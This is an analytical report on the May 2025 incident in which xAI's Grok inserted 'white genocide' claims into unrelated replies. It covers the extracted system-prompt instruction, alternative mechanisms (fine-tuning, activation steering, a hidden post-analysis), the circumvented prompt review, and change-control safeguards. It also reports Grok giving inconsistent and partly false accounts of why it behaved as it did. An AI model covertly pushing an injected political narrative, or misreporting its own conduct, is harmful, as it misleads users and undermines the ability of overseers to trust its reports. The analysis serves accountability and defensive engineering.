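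Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, then obtained what Grok presented as the "verbatim" text from its system prompt, which Defector prints in full. The text tells Grok that, in responding to queries, "you are to accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa ...", and to accept the farm attacks and the song as racially motivated. Grok is to acknowledge that the issue is complex, but to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". The text also tells Grok to call for more primary data while staying skeptical of mainstream accounts that dismiss the claims, and not to condone violence or genocide.

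Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reports that Tufekci warned Grok might have made this up. A single extraction cannot settle whether it did.

The text does fit the replies closely. An order to accept the claim while acknowledging its complexity would produce the odd mixture of "some argue" and "highly debated". The replies about the puppy and the landscape also contain skepticism of mainstream accounts and a sentence against violence, which would be unlikely in an ordinary answer about a puppy. The Decoder suspected that the same skepticism led Grok to question the Holocaust death toll the next day.

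However, the match between Grok's behavior and the instruction it gave Tufekci is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grok could search X. By the time Tufekci asked, X already contained Grok's replies and hundreds of users' theories about them. Landymore notes that in at least one conversation about the episode, Grok cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that somebody had tampered with it. Grok could have used that material to compose an instruction that fit its behavior.

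Part of Grok's answer to Tufekci looks like such a composition. After the supposed quotation, it added that the prompt "was embedded in my system instructions prior to the interactions on May 14, 2025", but a system prompt does not normally record when it was edited.

The clause "even if the query is unrelated" is also suspect. It describes the behavior people were complaining about, so an imitation of the prompt would be especially likely to include it. It would also be a strange request from someone trying to persuade people, since a remark about genocide under a kitten video is unlikely to convince anyone. But someone who wrote the line in a hurry and wanted the message to appear as often as possible might have included the clause without considering how such replies would look.

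Grok's later accounts do not establish why it behaved this way. It wrote to Nolan and Smith that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative. Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* quotes a reply in which Grok attributed its behavior to "a misalignment in my training data" and denied pushing a narrative on purpose. By then the instruction was probably gone from its input, so it was explaining its past behavior from whatever information it could find.

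Grok's unprompted remarks about being "instructed" are the best evidence from Grok itself, and they support the first clause of the extracted text. xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" supports these remarks, but it does not quote the change, so the exact wording is still unknown.

### A line in the prompt, a hidden analysis or a changed model

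While xAI was silent, outsiders tried to infer the cause from Grok's answers. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, thought the behavior looked like the result of "a recently applied patch". Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that xAI was probably just placing a lot of text about white genocide in front of users' messages. He reasoned that a subtler change would have taken much longer to make and would have affected only relevant questions.

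In the same article, Mark Riedl, who directs the School of Interactive Computing at Georgia Tech, also pointed to the system prompt but offered two alternatives involving the model's internals. The first was that xAI had fine-tuned Grok, which means training a finished model a little further on a set of new example answers. If the set is too narrow, the model can overfit, which means it learns the new pattern and applies it everywhere. A model trained on enough answers about farm murders may begin to discuss them when asked about baseball.

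Riedl's other alternative was steering. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found the activity inside its model Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The resulting "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing up the bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across and paying the toll, according to Platformer. Riedl thought someone could have done the same to Grok with the concept of white genocide, and added that nobody does this by accident.

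Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, suspected that the fault lay outside both the model and its system prompt. He doubted that the text Tufekci had posted was genuine, though he thought it might describe roughly what had happened. Because Grok had mentioned a "Post Analysis" in several replies, Fraser inferred that a separate model, with access to the web and X, first examines each post and writes an analysis, which xAI's software then inserts into Grok's input. If someone had told that first model to emphasize white genocide, every analysis would include the topic. Landymore explains that a user who extracted Grok's system prompt would then find no sign of the instruction.

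The sudden start and stop fit a prompt edit best, but they do not rule out a changed model. Fine-tuning and steering take time to prepare, but a company can switch to the altered model within minutes and switch back just as fast. The timing does make it unlikely that either method was used as a quick response to the week's news, since someone would have had to begin the work earlier.

The form of the replies is stronger evidence of an instruction in Grok's input. Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into its answers, so that a love story became the tale of a car longing to cross it. Grok often answered the question in full and then began a separate passage with "Regarding" or "On South Africa". Its statements that it was "instructed" to accept something are also easier to explain by an instruction in its input than by overfitting or steering.

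Grok's inconsistent position on the claim also suggests that the cause was a written instruction. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model both a topic and an attitude toward it, so the replies should have leaned more consistently one way. Steering could leave the attitude open, because it amplifies a subject without arguing for anything. But a model instructed to accept a claim that its training and search results both contradict should produce the kind of compromise that users saw. Riedl told 404 Media that language models can behave unpredictably when a hidden instruction conflicts with their other instructions.

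The strange replies also appeared in only one product, which Wiggers identified as the @grok account on X. If the account and the chat assistant ran the same copy of the model, a change to its weights would have affected both. xAI may have kept a separate copy for the account, so this evidence is only moderately strong, but an edit to the account's own prompt would explain it without further assumptions.

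In June, a group of computer scientists reported in an article for The Conversation, republished by Talking Points Memo as *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, that independent researchers had produced similar answers by putting a couple of sentences in front of users' questions. The sentences told the model always to treat claims of white genocide as true and to cite chants such as "Kill the Boer". This shows that a short text is enough to cause the behavior, though not that such a text caused it on 14 May.

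xAI's statement, which names the "Grok response bot's prompt on X", all but rules out Riedl's alternatives, unless the company was lying about the mechanism. It does less damage to Fraser's hypothesis. "The bot's prompt" could mean the system prompt alone, or everything that xAI's software puts in front of the model, an analysis included. Two details even favor Fraser. The reply to "Are we fucked?" describes the genocide as something Grok must accept "based on the provided facts", which sounds like a reference to an attached document. And an analysis that a separate model wrote for each post would vary from post to post, which could explain why the Dril joke got a normal answer. However, Grok also varies its answers by chance, and Gizmodo suggested that so many people must have asked about that post before that the reply might not have been fresh.

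The most likely explanation is that someone added an instruction to the text Grok received before replying, probably in its system prompt. UnHerd relays a theory that a developer noticed the growing number of questions about white genocide, wrote a rule that Grok should present the subject as controversial without dismissing it, and did not foresee that the rule would apply everywhere. This could have happened whether or not the rule was in the system prompt. The theory is more favorable to xAI than the extracted text, which instructed Grok to accept the claim. It also doesn't easily explain the replies stating that Grok had been instructed to accept the genocide "as real".

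### How one instruction reached every subject

Most lines in a system prompt, including the February one, affect a reply only when the user raises the subject they cover. An instruction that begins "When responding to queries" applies to every reply, because every post that tags the bot is a query.

The model must then decide whether the line is relevant, and its training pushes it toward including too much. Developers train models to follow the system prompt, and a model cannot check what the author meant. If the prompt contains an unconditional sentence about South Africa, its presence is a reason to think that the developer wants South Africa in the answer. A clause such as "even if the query is unrelated" would remove any doubt, but the June article suggests that it was not necessary, because the sentences it quotes include the words "be sure to always" but no such clause.

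The way people use the @grok bot made this worse. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, four out of five requests were replies in an existing thread, and typical ones were as short as "Is this true?" and "Explain this post". To answer, the model has to identify what "this" refers to. A photo of a puppy contains no claim, but the extracted instruction did, if something like it was in the input. Grok's reply to the puppy photo begins, "The claim of a 'white genocide' in South Africa is highly contested", which is a sensible answer to "Is this true?" if "this" is the claim in the prompt.

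That would account for the two kinds of reply. When the question was vague, as with the puppy, the piglet and the landscape, Grok had room to spend most or all of its answer on South Africa. It answered specific questions, such as those about Henderson's statistics or HBO's name, and then added a paragraph to satisfy the instruction. The Scherzer reply is harder to classify, since the user had asked Grok to fact-check a specific figure.

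Grok's apologies and promises had no lasting effect because xAI's software put the same instructions in front of each new question. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that when users told Grok it was off topic, it would apologize and then return to South Africa. In an exchange preserved by Ars Technica, one user asked, "you ok?" Grok replied that it was "functioning fine" and that its recent off-topic answers were "not ideal", wrote two sentences about white genocide and the song, and promised to stay on topic in future.

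Google had made a comparable mistake a year earlier. Its Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope, apparently because Google had tried to stop it from drawing every lawyer as a man. DiResta points out that the correction applied even when users explicitly asked for male popes. Whatever Google had added, it made no exception for historical subjects or explicit instructions.

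The missing limit also exposed the Grok edit. If the instruction had begun "If a user asks about farm attacks in South Africa", Grok would have slanted its answers only in threads where people were already arguing about them. Those answers would have looked like a chatbot's usual hedging on a disputed subject. To notice the edit, users would have had to compare Grok's answers with its earlier ones, as The Decoder did in April.

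## xAI's explanation of the May edit, and who was responsible

xAI made no public comment on the South Africa replies until late on Thursday 15 May, by which time it was already Friday in Europe. Earlier that day OpenAI's Sam Altman had mocked the silence, posting that he was sure xAI would "provide a full and transparent explanation soon", as CNBC Africa reports. The explanation was a short post on X from the company's own account.

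### The statement, claim by claim

VentureBeat prints the text of the post. In it, xAI first gave a time for the edit, "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May. California is on daylight time in May, so 3:15 PST would be 4:15 a.m. on local clocks, but xAI almost certainly meant 3:15 local time, which is how the press took it. The word "approximately" is odder, because a change log normally records the exact second. xAI either rounded the time or worked it out from something less precise.

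xAI said that in May 2025 "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The company did not say who made it.

xAI described the edit as one that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and did not name the topic. The phrase covers less than users had seen. A rule about how to answer questions on farm murders would also direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it would not explain the paragraphs under photos of puppies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had tried the bot on Wednesday with a picture from the Westminster dog show. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and "made a mistake", so that it came up far more often than intended. Golbeck's reason was that chatbot answers normally vary, while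 these kept making nearly identical points. An instruction to cover certain points would have the same effect, even though the replies disagreed about whether the genocide was real. xAI neither confirmed nor denied that the edit had misfired.

The company also said that the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", without citing a policy. It may have meant a rule about political content, or only the rule that someone must review prompt changes, which the edit would have broken even if its wording had been harmless. As for the values, The Register's *Whodunit?* (2025) quotes the bot's published instructions, which mention "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality".

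xAI said, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." If that is accurate, xAI had a review process for prompts on 14 May, but someone could still change the live prompt without going through it. "Circumvented" could mean that an engineer edited the live settings directly, used a permission reserved for emergencies, or approved their own change. This failure differs from the one in February, when reviewers reportedly missed the line.

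xAI called its investigation "thorough". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp of 4:50 a.m. UTC on 16 May, so xAI announced the result less than 43 hours after the edit. That is long enough to find out which account changed a piece of text, provided the system keeps records. It is rather short for establishing why someone did it and whether anybody else knew. xAI published no findings beyond the statement, and mentioned no outside investigator.

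### The three promises and what xAI left out

xAI then announced three remedies:

1. "Starting now", it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review them and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".
2. It would add checks and measures to "ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review".
3. It was setting up a 24/7 monitoring team for bad answers "not caught by automated systems", so that it could "respond faster if all other measures fail".

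xAI kept the first promise at once, in that the Associated Press could read instructions on GitHub that Thursday. The second had no date and no description of the checks. It does contain an admission, because a company that promises to make something impossible concedes that it had been possible. With the third, xAI acknowledged that automated systems might miss a fault like this one and that it wanted to react faster.

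xAI did not publish the text of the edit, so nobody can check the instruction that Zeynep Tufekci extracted against the original. The prompts xAI did post do not include the disputed text, because the company had already removed it. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI also did not explain how the change got past its approval process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved.

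xAI also didn't say when it detected or removed the edit. Bloomberg Law and The Register both report that xAI reversed the change, and Grok's behavior supports this, but the statement as VentureBeat prints it doesn't mention a reversal. Without those times, the third promise, a monitoring team, is hard to judge. xAI was slow to respond if staff noticed the fault before dawn and needed all day to fix it, or slow to notice if they learned of it from users' screenshots in the afternoon. A monitoring team might help with either problem, but nobody outside the company can tell how long each step took.

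Some of xAI's reticence is defensible. In February an OpenAI engineer had attacked Babuschkin for publicly blaming an employee, and xAI may have decided to say less in May. But protecting an employee only justifies withholding the name, not the sentence the employee wrote or when xAI found it.

### Where "rogue employee" came from

The phrase "rogue employee", which many people remember as xAI's explanation in May, came from Grok and does not appear in the company's statement. When a user asked Grok whether it had been put in timeout, it replied that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission on May 14", in an exchange that VentureBeat quotes. Grok added that it had only followed the script it was given, "like a good AI!" Nolan had already used "rogue employee" in February to summarize Babuschkin's account, and Grok could easily have combined xAI's statement with the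 older coverage.

The press soon blurred the difference. An early version of the Associated Press story, carried by the television station WAVY, says "the company didn't say who" had made the change. The version in Newsday says "an employee at xAI" made it. The New York Times' headline, *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025), also attributes the change to an employee. The Daily Beast's *Musk's xAI Scrambles to Explain Its Chatbot's White Genocide Rants* attributes the claim about a rogue employee to xAI itself, and Calcalist, an Israeli business paper, calls the employee "disgruntled".

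"Employee" is a fair inference, because xAI's second promise was about stopping employees from modifying the prompt. "Rogue" and "disgruntled" describe a motive, which xAI had not given. Repetition in several outlets is not further evidence, since most of them cite the same post.

### The Holocaust answer

That Thursday, a user asked Grok how many Jews Hitler killed. Grok answered that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", put the number at around 6 million. It then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", arguing that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. It also called the tragedy undeniable and condemned genocide. Rolling Stone noticed the reply first, according to TechCrunch's *Grok says it's 'skeptical' about Holocaust death toll, then blames 'programming error'*. TechCrunch also cites the US State Department's definition of Holocaust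 denial, which includes gross minimization of the number of victims.

On Friday, Grok's account attributed its Holocaust reply to a "programming error" of 14 May and said the denial was not intentional, The Guardian reports. The account wrote that an unauthorized change had caused Grok to question mainstream narratives, and that xAI had corrected this by 15 May, "stating it was a rogue employee's action". xAI's statement does not contain that phrase, so the explanation was wrong on at least that point. In another reply, quoted by Futurism, Grok defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". Neither reply is evidence of what happened, but the first made headlines, such as The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial*.

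The wording of the Holocaust reply is a better argument for a link. The reply contains a call for primary evidence, doubt about mainstream sources and a condemnation of genocide, much as the instruction that Tufekci extracted required. The Decoder therefore suggested that the order to doubt mainstream narratives about South Africa had also affected Grok's answer about the Holocaust, probably unintentionally. Copying is not an obvious alternative explanation, because a search for Holocaust statistics is unlikely to have turned up Tufekci's screenshot.

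However, Grok had apparently stopped bringing up South Africa by late Wednesday. Its response to CNBC on Thursday morning was that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas, whereas a response the day before had mentioned "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". If xAI had removed the whole edit by then, the edit could not have shaped Thursday's response, but the removal may have been incomplete or may not have reached every server at once.

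But approved instructions may have been enough to produce this reply. The lines xAI published that evening included "You are extremely skeptical" and an order not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and a model could apply both to a question about the Holocaust. That would be more embarrassing for xAI, because the fault would lie in wording the company had chosen.

Sources disagree about whether xAI blamed the earlier code change for Grok's Holocaust reply. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it did. The Decoder reported in a 19 May update that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. The most likely explanation is that DeepLearning.AI mistook Grok's post for a company statement. To settle the matter, xAI would have to show which instructions were live when Grok wrote the reply. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok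 was answering questions about South Africa and the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

### The two attributions compared

| Detail | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke for xAI | Igor Babuschkin, in his own posts | The company account |
| Who made the edit | An unnamed newcomer who had worked at OpenAI | Not stated, though xAI implied an employee |
| Motive | To help, after negative posts on X | Not stated |
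| Review | The employee asked nobody for confirmation, and reviewers reportedly missed the line | Someone circumvented it |
| Text of the edit | Public, and confirmed by Babuschkin | Never published in the statement |
| Musk's role | "Not involved at any point" | Not mentioned |
| Consequences for the person | Kept the job | Not stated |

Babuschkin's February account had weak points, but it was specific enough for outsiders to dispute. xAI's May explanation was so vague that almost nothing in it could turn out to be false. Companies facing lawsuits and hostile reporters often write this way, so the vagueness alone is not a sign of guilt.

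The Decoder had pointed out that the prompt isn't the only way to steer a chatbot, since Grok's answers about Musk had softened in April although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for openness about those other controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

Both times, xAI said that someone had made the edit without approval. DiResta noted that this was the second time in three months that xAI had given this explanation, and that it remained unclear who had made the change. Musk had not acknowledged the episode at that point. He was posting about South African politics and his character in the video game Diablo.

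### Whether anyone has identified the author since

None of the following accounts identifies who made the May edit, though people have had several chances to do so, some of them under oath.

Musk testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers could therefore question him about it, but they seem to have done so little. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that nobody had yet raised Grok's racist posts that week, although OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, suggested that the chatbot had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading something racist does not make the reader racist. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was in the quiet period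 before its share sale, which let Musk avoid elaborating on xAI's business.

That sale required SpaceX to tell investors about its risks. In the passages of its *S-1/A* on the regulation of its AI products, SpaceX warned about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes and disclosed investigations into sexualized images, but did not discuss the May edit. When PC Gamer covered the prospectus, it still had only xAI's phrase "unauthorised modification" to explain the edit.

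In June 2026 a former insider, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX. Kim had joined xAI in 2024, rose to a leading position within months and was still there in May 2025. He alleged that the co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to give the leadership a presentation on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba defied his directives. In October Kim testified before the New York City Council. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he spoke about Grok's possible help with bombs and biological weapons, and about pressure from the company to bypass safety features. A SpaceX representative told the same hearing that she knew nothing about his dismissal, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, later accused her of lying. Neither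 Claims Journal nor Kang mentions the South Africa edit.

### An employee acting alone

If whoever made the edit acted on private motives, that person must have been able to get around review, had a reason to want "white genocide" in Grok's answers, and consulted nobody who could have stopped it. xAI conceded that the person could get around review. The other two conditions depend on xAI's description of the edit as "unauthorized" and its implication that an employee was to blame.

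The edit could have been politically motivated. The arrival of the Afrikaner refugees had put the subject in the American news two days before, so an engineer with strong opinions about it did not need Musk's posts as a prompt. The edit could also have been careless, such as a badly written rule about a subject that was suddenly coming up a lot. VentureBeat mentions a failed experiment as one possibility.

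The Register raises another possibility, that a rebel wanted to draw attention to Musk's views by making them look ridiculous. Sabotage would explain why the topic turned up under kitten videos, because a saboteur wants people to notice. It fits the content of the replies less well. Many were hedged, and several cited the courts that had rejected the claim. Someone who controlled the bot's instructions and wanted to humiliate Musk could have made the replies far more embarrassing.

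The main reasons to doubt xAI's explanation are that the company is its only source and that blaming one unauthorized person suits it better than any other account would. Both edits also favored Musk's side of an argument. Two employees with unrelated private motives might produce that pattern, but it would be something of a coincidence.

### An employee who guessed what Musk wanted

On this account, the insider who edited the prompt still acted without orders, but did so to please Musk. That person would need to have known Musk's opinion, seen Grok contradicting it in public, and expected him to welcome a correction.

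The first two conditions were easy to meet, since Grok had been contradicting Musk under his own posts for weeks. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* reports that Musk shared the video of white crosses the day before the edit. The Register quotes another fact check in which Grok described Musk as "just a billionaire amplifying a skewed perspective". An engineer who read those replies could have thought Grok needed fixing.

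The evidence in that paragraph is circumstantial and shows only that an insider could have had this motive. The February edit is better evidence, because Babuschkin attributed it to an employee with much the same motive. If the company had one such employee in February, it may well have had another in May. Gizmodo suspects Musk but allows that staff may have wanted to tilt the bot in their boss's favor. The Register calls a staffer currying favor the more likely explanation, though its tone is too sarcastic for this to be strong evidence.

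The February edit also gives a reason to doubt that someone made the May edit to please Musk. People ridiculed xAI within a day of the February edit, and its staff almost certainly knew that. Anyone hoping to please Musk in May therefore had a recent example of how such help could backfire. This objection would be stronger if the employee who made the February edit had lost their job.

This account and the previous one describe the same act and differ only in what the person who made the edit was thinking. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to learn which is correct without that person's messages or testimony.

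### An instruction from Musk

Musk would be directly responsible only if he asked someone to change how Grok treated the subject, that person skipped review, and xAI then called the result unauthorized. His opinion is well documented, but no published evidence shows that he gave the instruction. Gizmodo, which argues that he was involved, says it has no proof.

Gizmodo begins its case by noting that xAI's sentence describing the edit avoids the word "employee" where a reader would expect it. But the statement does mention employees a few lines later, and a lawyer's caution would explain the wording just as well.

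Musk has intervened in a live product over a personal grievance. In 2023, as Platformer first reported, he was upset that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had received 29 million impressions and his own only 9 million. He flew to Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded changes to the algorithm, after which users saw a flood of his posts. He did this openly, through staff who knew the order came from him.

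The time of the edit doesn't show whether Musk was involved. People joked that only he would be awake at 3:15 a.m., but he was traveling in the Gulf with Trump, and it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar. An Associated Press photograph published by Newser shows him arriving for a state dinner in Doha that day. He could still have sent a message from there.

Later events offer some support. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes an analysis in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" about political violence and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had told the bot to give "politically incorrect" answers, and under that prompt it attributed more violence to the left. Musk's complaints could evidently lead to changes in the prompt. This is still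 only circumstantial evidence about the May edit, and it also points the other way, because an owner who can have the prompt changed officially has little need for an unauthorized edit. The same article still describes the May edit as a staffer's unilateral act.

Grok made that point itself when Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked whether the rogue employee was Musk. It replied that the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply is worthless as testimony, but the argument is worth considering. Musk would not have to sneak, but he might not wait for a review either. If he had told an engineer to fix Grok's answers at once, and the engineer had skipped the usual steps, xAI could truthfully have written that someone circumvented the review process. It would have been stranger, though, for xAI to say that its owner's order violated the company's core values.

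Babuschkin's denial in February deserves to be taken seriously. He was the head of engineering, he addressed the question directly, and nothing published since contradicts him. But his denial covers only February. xAI did not repeat it in May. The omission is notable, but xAI declined to give any description of who made the edit, so it would not be expected to rule out individuals. In a lawsuit, Kim alleges that a senior figure at the company disregarded Musk's directives. These are a plaintiff's allegations about safety testing, so they are little evidence either way about a political edit.

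The best of the three explanations is that an employee made the edit based on a guess about what Musk wanted. It is slightly stronger than the others, mainly because xAI described such an employee in February. The evidence consists almost entirely of motive and timing. xAI could probably settle the question with the record of the change and the messages sent around the same time.

### The person and the open route

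The May instruction reached users only because xAI's system let it through. xAI's statement covers both that failure and the person responsible, but press coverage focused mostly on the person. Users had exposed the February instruction 80 days earlier, and Babuschkin had treated it as one new employee's lapse. In May, someone could still change the live prompt without approval.

Blaming an individual explains the edit's content, but not why one person could change what the bot told everyone who tagged it. A company with hundreds of employees should expect that one of them will eventually be careless, resentful or too eager to please, and the same safeguard would stop any of them. These differences matter even less to users. The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Register that inconsistent behavior means people can't trust a model, whether the behavior arose in the model or its corporate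 owners altered it deliberately.

As worded, the barrier xAI promised applied only to "xAI employees", who would not be able to modify the prompt without review. A working review would have given a colleague the chance to refuse an edit by an employee acting alone or trying to please Musk. But if Musk had ordered the edit, the reviewer would have had to decide whether to refuse the company's owner.

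## Who can change a live prompt, and what makes review binding

xAI admitted in May 2025 that someone had "circumvented" its review of prompt changes, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reported. Review therefore existed as a rule, but on at least one route the live system accepted a new prompt without checking for an approval.

### A rule and a barrier

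A company can ask its engineers to get a colleague's approval before they change a prompt, and most will, but an engineer in a hurry can ignore the request. To make review binding, the company can set up its deployment system, the software that moves new versions onto the live servers, to reject any version without a recorded approval.

In February, Babuschkin regretted that the employee had not asked for confirmation, which suggests that approval depended on people remembering to ask. Enforced approval would have held the employee's change to the prompt until a colleague accepted it, even if the employee never thought to ask.

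Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI had not explained how an unauthorized person could have such extensive access to the prompt, or why nobody noticed at first. That slightly misreads xAI's statement, which called the modification unauthorized but did not describe the person. Someone who works on Grok's prompt every day may have been allowed to open the file but not to publish a change alone. Access controls that only block outsiders would not prevent such a change.

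### Why prompts are easy to leave unprotected

A system prompt can change a chatbot's behavior as much as new code can, but a company can easily end up protecting it less, partly because a prompt doesn't look like code. A programming mistake often stops the program or fails a test, so engineers expect code to be dangerous and have built checks around it. A prompt will run with any English sentence in it, so the instruction to ignore sources about Musk and Trump caused no error message.

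Companies like prompts because they can change them within minutes, as xAI did when Grok named people it said deserved the death penalty. A slow approval process reduces that advantage, and companies are most tempted to skip it when embarrassing screenshots are spreading.

Software security standards also allow organizations to leave prompts out of change review. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Its control for managing changes, CM-3, first requires an organization to determine which types of change the control covers. A prompt seems to fit NIST's definition of a configuration setting, a parameter that affects how a system functions, but CM-3 protects prompts only if the organization includes them.

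Google has described stricter review rules for its own services. As of May 2024, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (Borg is the software that runs the company's services across its machines), settings supplied at deployment went through the same review as code, so an engineer could not change even one parameter without review. Google mainly wanted to protect user data, so services with no access to sensitive data could have a looser policy or, in some cases, turn the check off. Google also used other controls for some machine-learning code that engineers revise too often for a person to review every version.

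A bot that reads public posts and writes public replies may need no private data, so a company that ranks its systems by data access might classify the bot's prompt as low-risk. That ranking would not account for the harm from the May edit, which leaked no data but gave many people a strange political answer.

### From draft to live service

The death-penalty sentence from February is a good example of a legitimate edit, because it was urgent and almost nobody would object to it. Suppose an engineer wants to add it to Grok's prompt at a company that follows both NIST's catalogue of controls and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification that includes ideas from Google's system. xAI's statement mentioned neither, but together they describe what xAI would have to do to keep its promise that employees "can't modify" the prompt without review. NIST lists no changes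 to the text of the main controls involved here in its latest catalogue update, from August 2025.

The engineer drafts the change by adding the sentence to a copy of the prompt in a version control system, which stores every earlier version. From its second level upward, SLSA's *Source* requires that system to record who made each change and when, at the time of the change and in a form that is hard to tamper with. An account reconstructed later from memory and chat messages is weaker evidence.

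The engineer does not need access to the live service to do this. Under the principle of least privilege (control AC-6), people get only the access their assigned tasks require. Control CM-5 applies the same idea to changes, requiring the organization to "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on who may make them. An optional addition to CM-5 limits who can alter live systems and has the company regularly check who still has that power. NIST's reason is that a change to one component can have far-reaching effects, and developers sometimes don't know what else depends on it.

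Another addition to CM-3 requires the company to test a change before finalizing it. Under CM-4, staff can do this in a separate environment, where they look for flaws, incompatibilities and "intentional malice". For a prompt, staff would run the new text on a copy of the bot that cannot post.

NIST's control AC-5, separation of duties, requires the company to decide which tasks must not fall to the same person and to set access rights accordingly. This is meant to reduce the harm one person can do without an accomplice. NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records, because someone who did both could grant themselves access and then remove the evidence.

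CM-5 has a stronger version called dual authorization, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. NIST suggests rotating this duty so that the same pair doesn't always approve each other's work. SLSA's fourth and highest level likewise requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of versions from which the company releases.

SLSA requires reviewers to approve the final text of a change, so if the engineer alters a word after the review, a colleague must review it again. The reviewer must also see clearly what the result of the change will be. An approval is valid in only one context. If xAI kept the prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot in separate repositories, a sentence approved for one would need a new approval before anyone copied it to the other.

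Review becomes binding at deployment, when a change goes live. CM-3 includes an automated function to "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received". At Google, a new job needs a cryptographic certificate to identify itself to other services, and Borg's central controller checks the job against the service's policy before issuing one. Google notes that the check applies even when the employee requesting the deployment is otherwise authorized. If xAI had had such a check on every route to the live prompt, an unreviewed edit could not have reached Grok.

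In an emergency, an engineer may have no time to wait for a reviewer, for example if Grok is naming people who should die and everyone else is asleep. For such cases NIST has an audited override, AC-3(10), which lets certain roles bypass the automatic barrier under conditions set in advance and records that they did. At Google, a developer can bypass the barrier alone but has to submit a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

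A company could limit the override further by letting one person restore an old prompt while requiring two to introduce new wording. The old text has already passed review, so restoring it is much less risky.

**Checking what is running.** Approving a file does not prove that the bot is using it. An addition to CM-3 has the company review its systems for unauthorized changes, and CM-6 lists possible responses: alert staff, restore the approved setting or, in extreme cases, stop the system. Google checks its running jobs at least once a day, which would be too slow for a prompt. The May edit was live for roughly eight hours, possibly more, and a single daily check at a random time would have had only a one-in-three chance of falling within those eight hours.

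A prompt is short enough for a computer to check every minute. The computer can calculate a hash of the running text, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Grok's prompts are templates that differ by user and by setting, so the comparison has to cover the template, the rules for filling it in, and the directions that accompany search results, where the line added in February was.

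**Rollback.** Under an addition to CM-2, the control for a system's agreed baseline, the company keeps earlier versions so that it can restore them. If the death-penalty sentence made Grok refuse questions about the history of capital punishment, staff could put the previous prompt back instead of writing a correction under pressure.

Most of these steps are automatic. The human cost of adding one sentence is that a colleague has to read it.

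### What an automated test would catch

The test before release might have caught one of the two edits but would almost certainly have missed the other. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that an edit contaminates 5% of answers to unrelated questions, so that one reply in twenty about baseball or puppies brings up South Africa. Before release, a program puts 100 such questions to the bot and looks for answers that stray from the subject. Each answer has a probability of 0.95 of being clean. If the answers are independent of each other, all 100 are clean with a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.006. The test therefore catches the edit with this probability:

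1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

In general, if the edit contaminates a share *p* of answers and the test has *n* questions, the probability of seeing at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It falls quickly for rarer faults:

| Share of unrelated answers contaminated | 20 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.3% |
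| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

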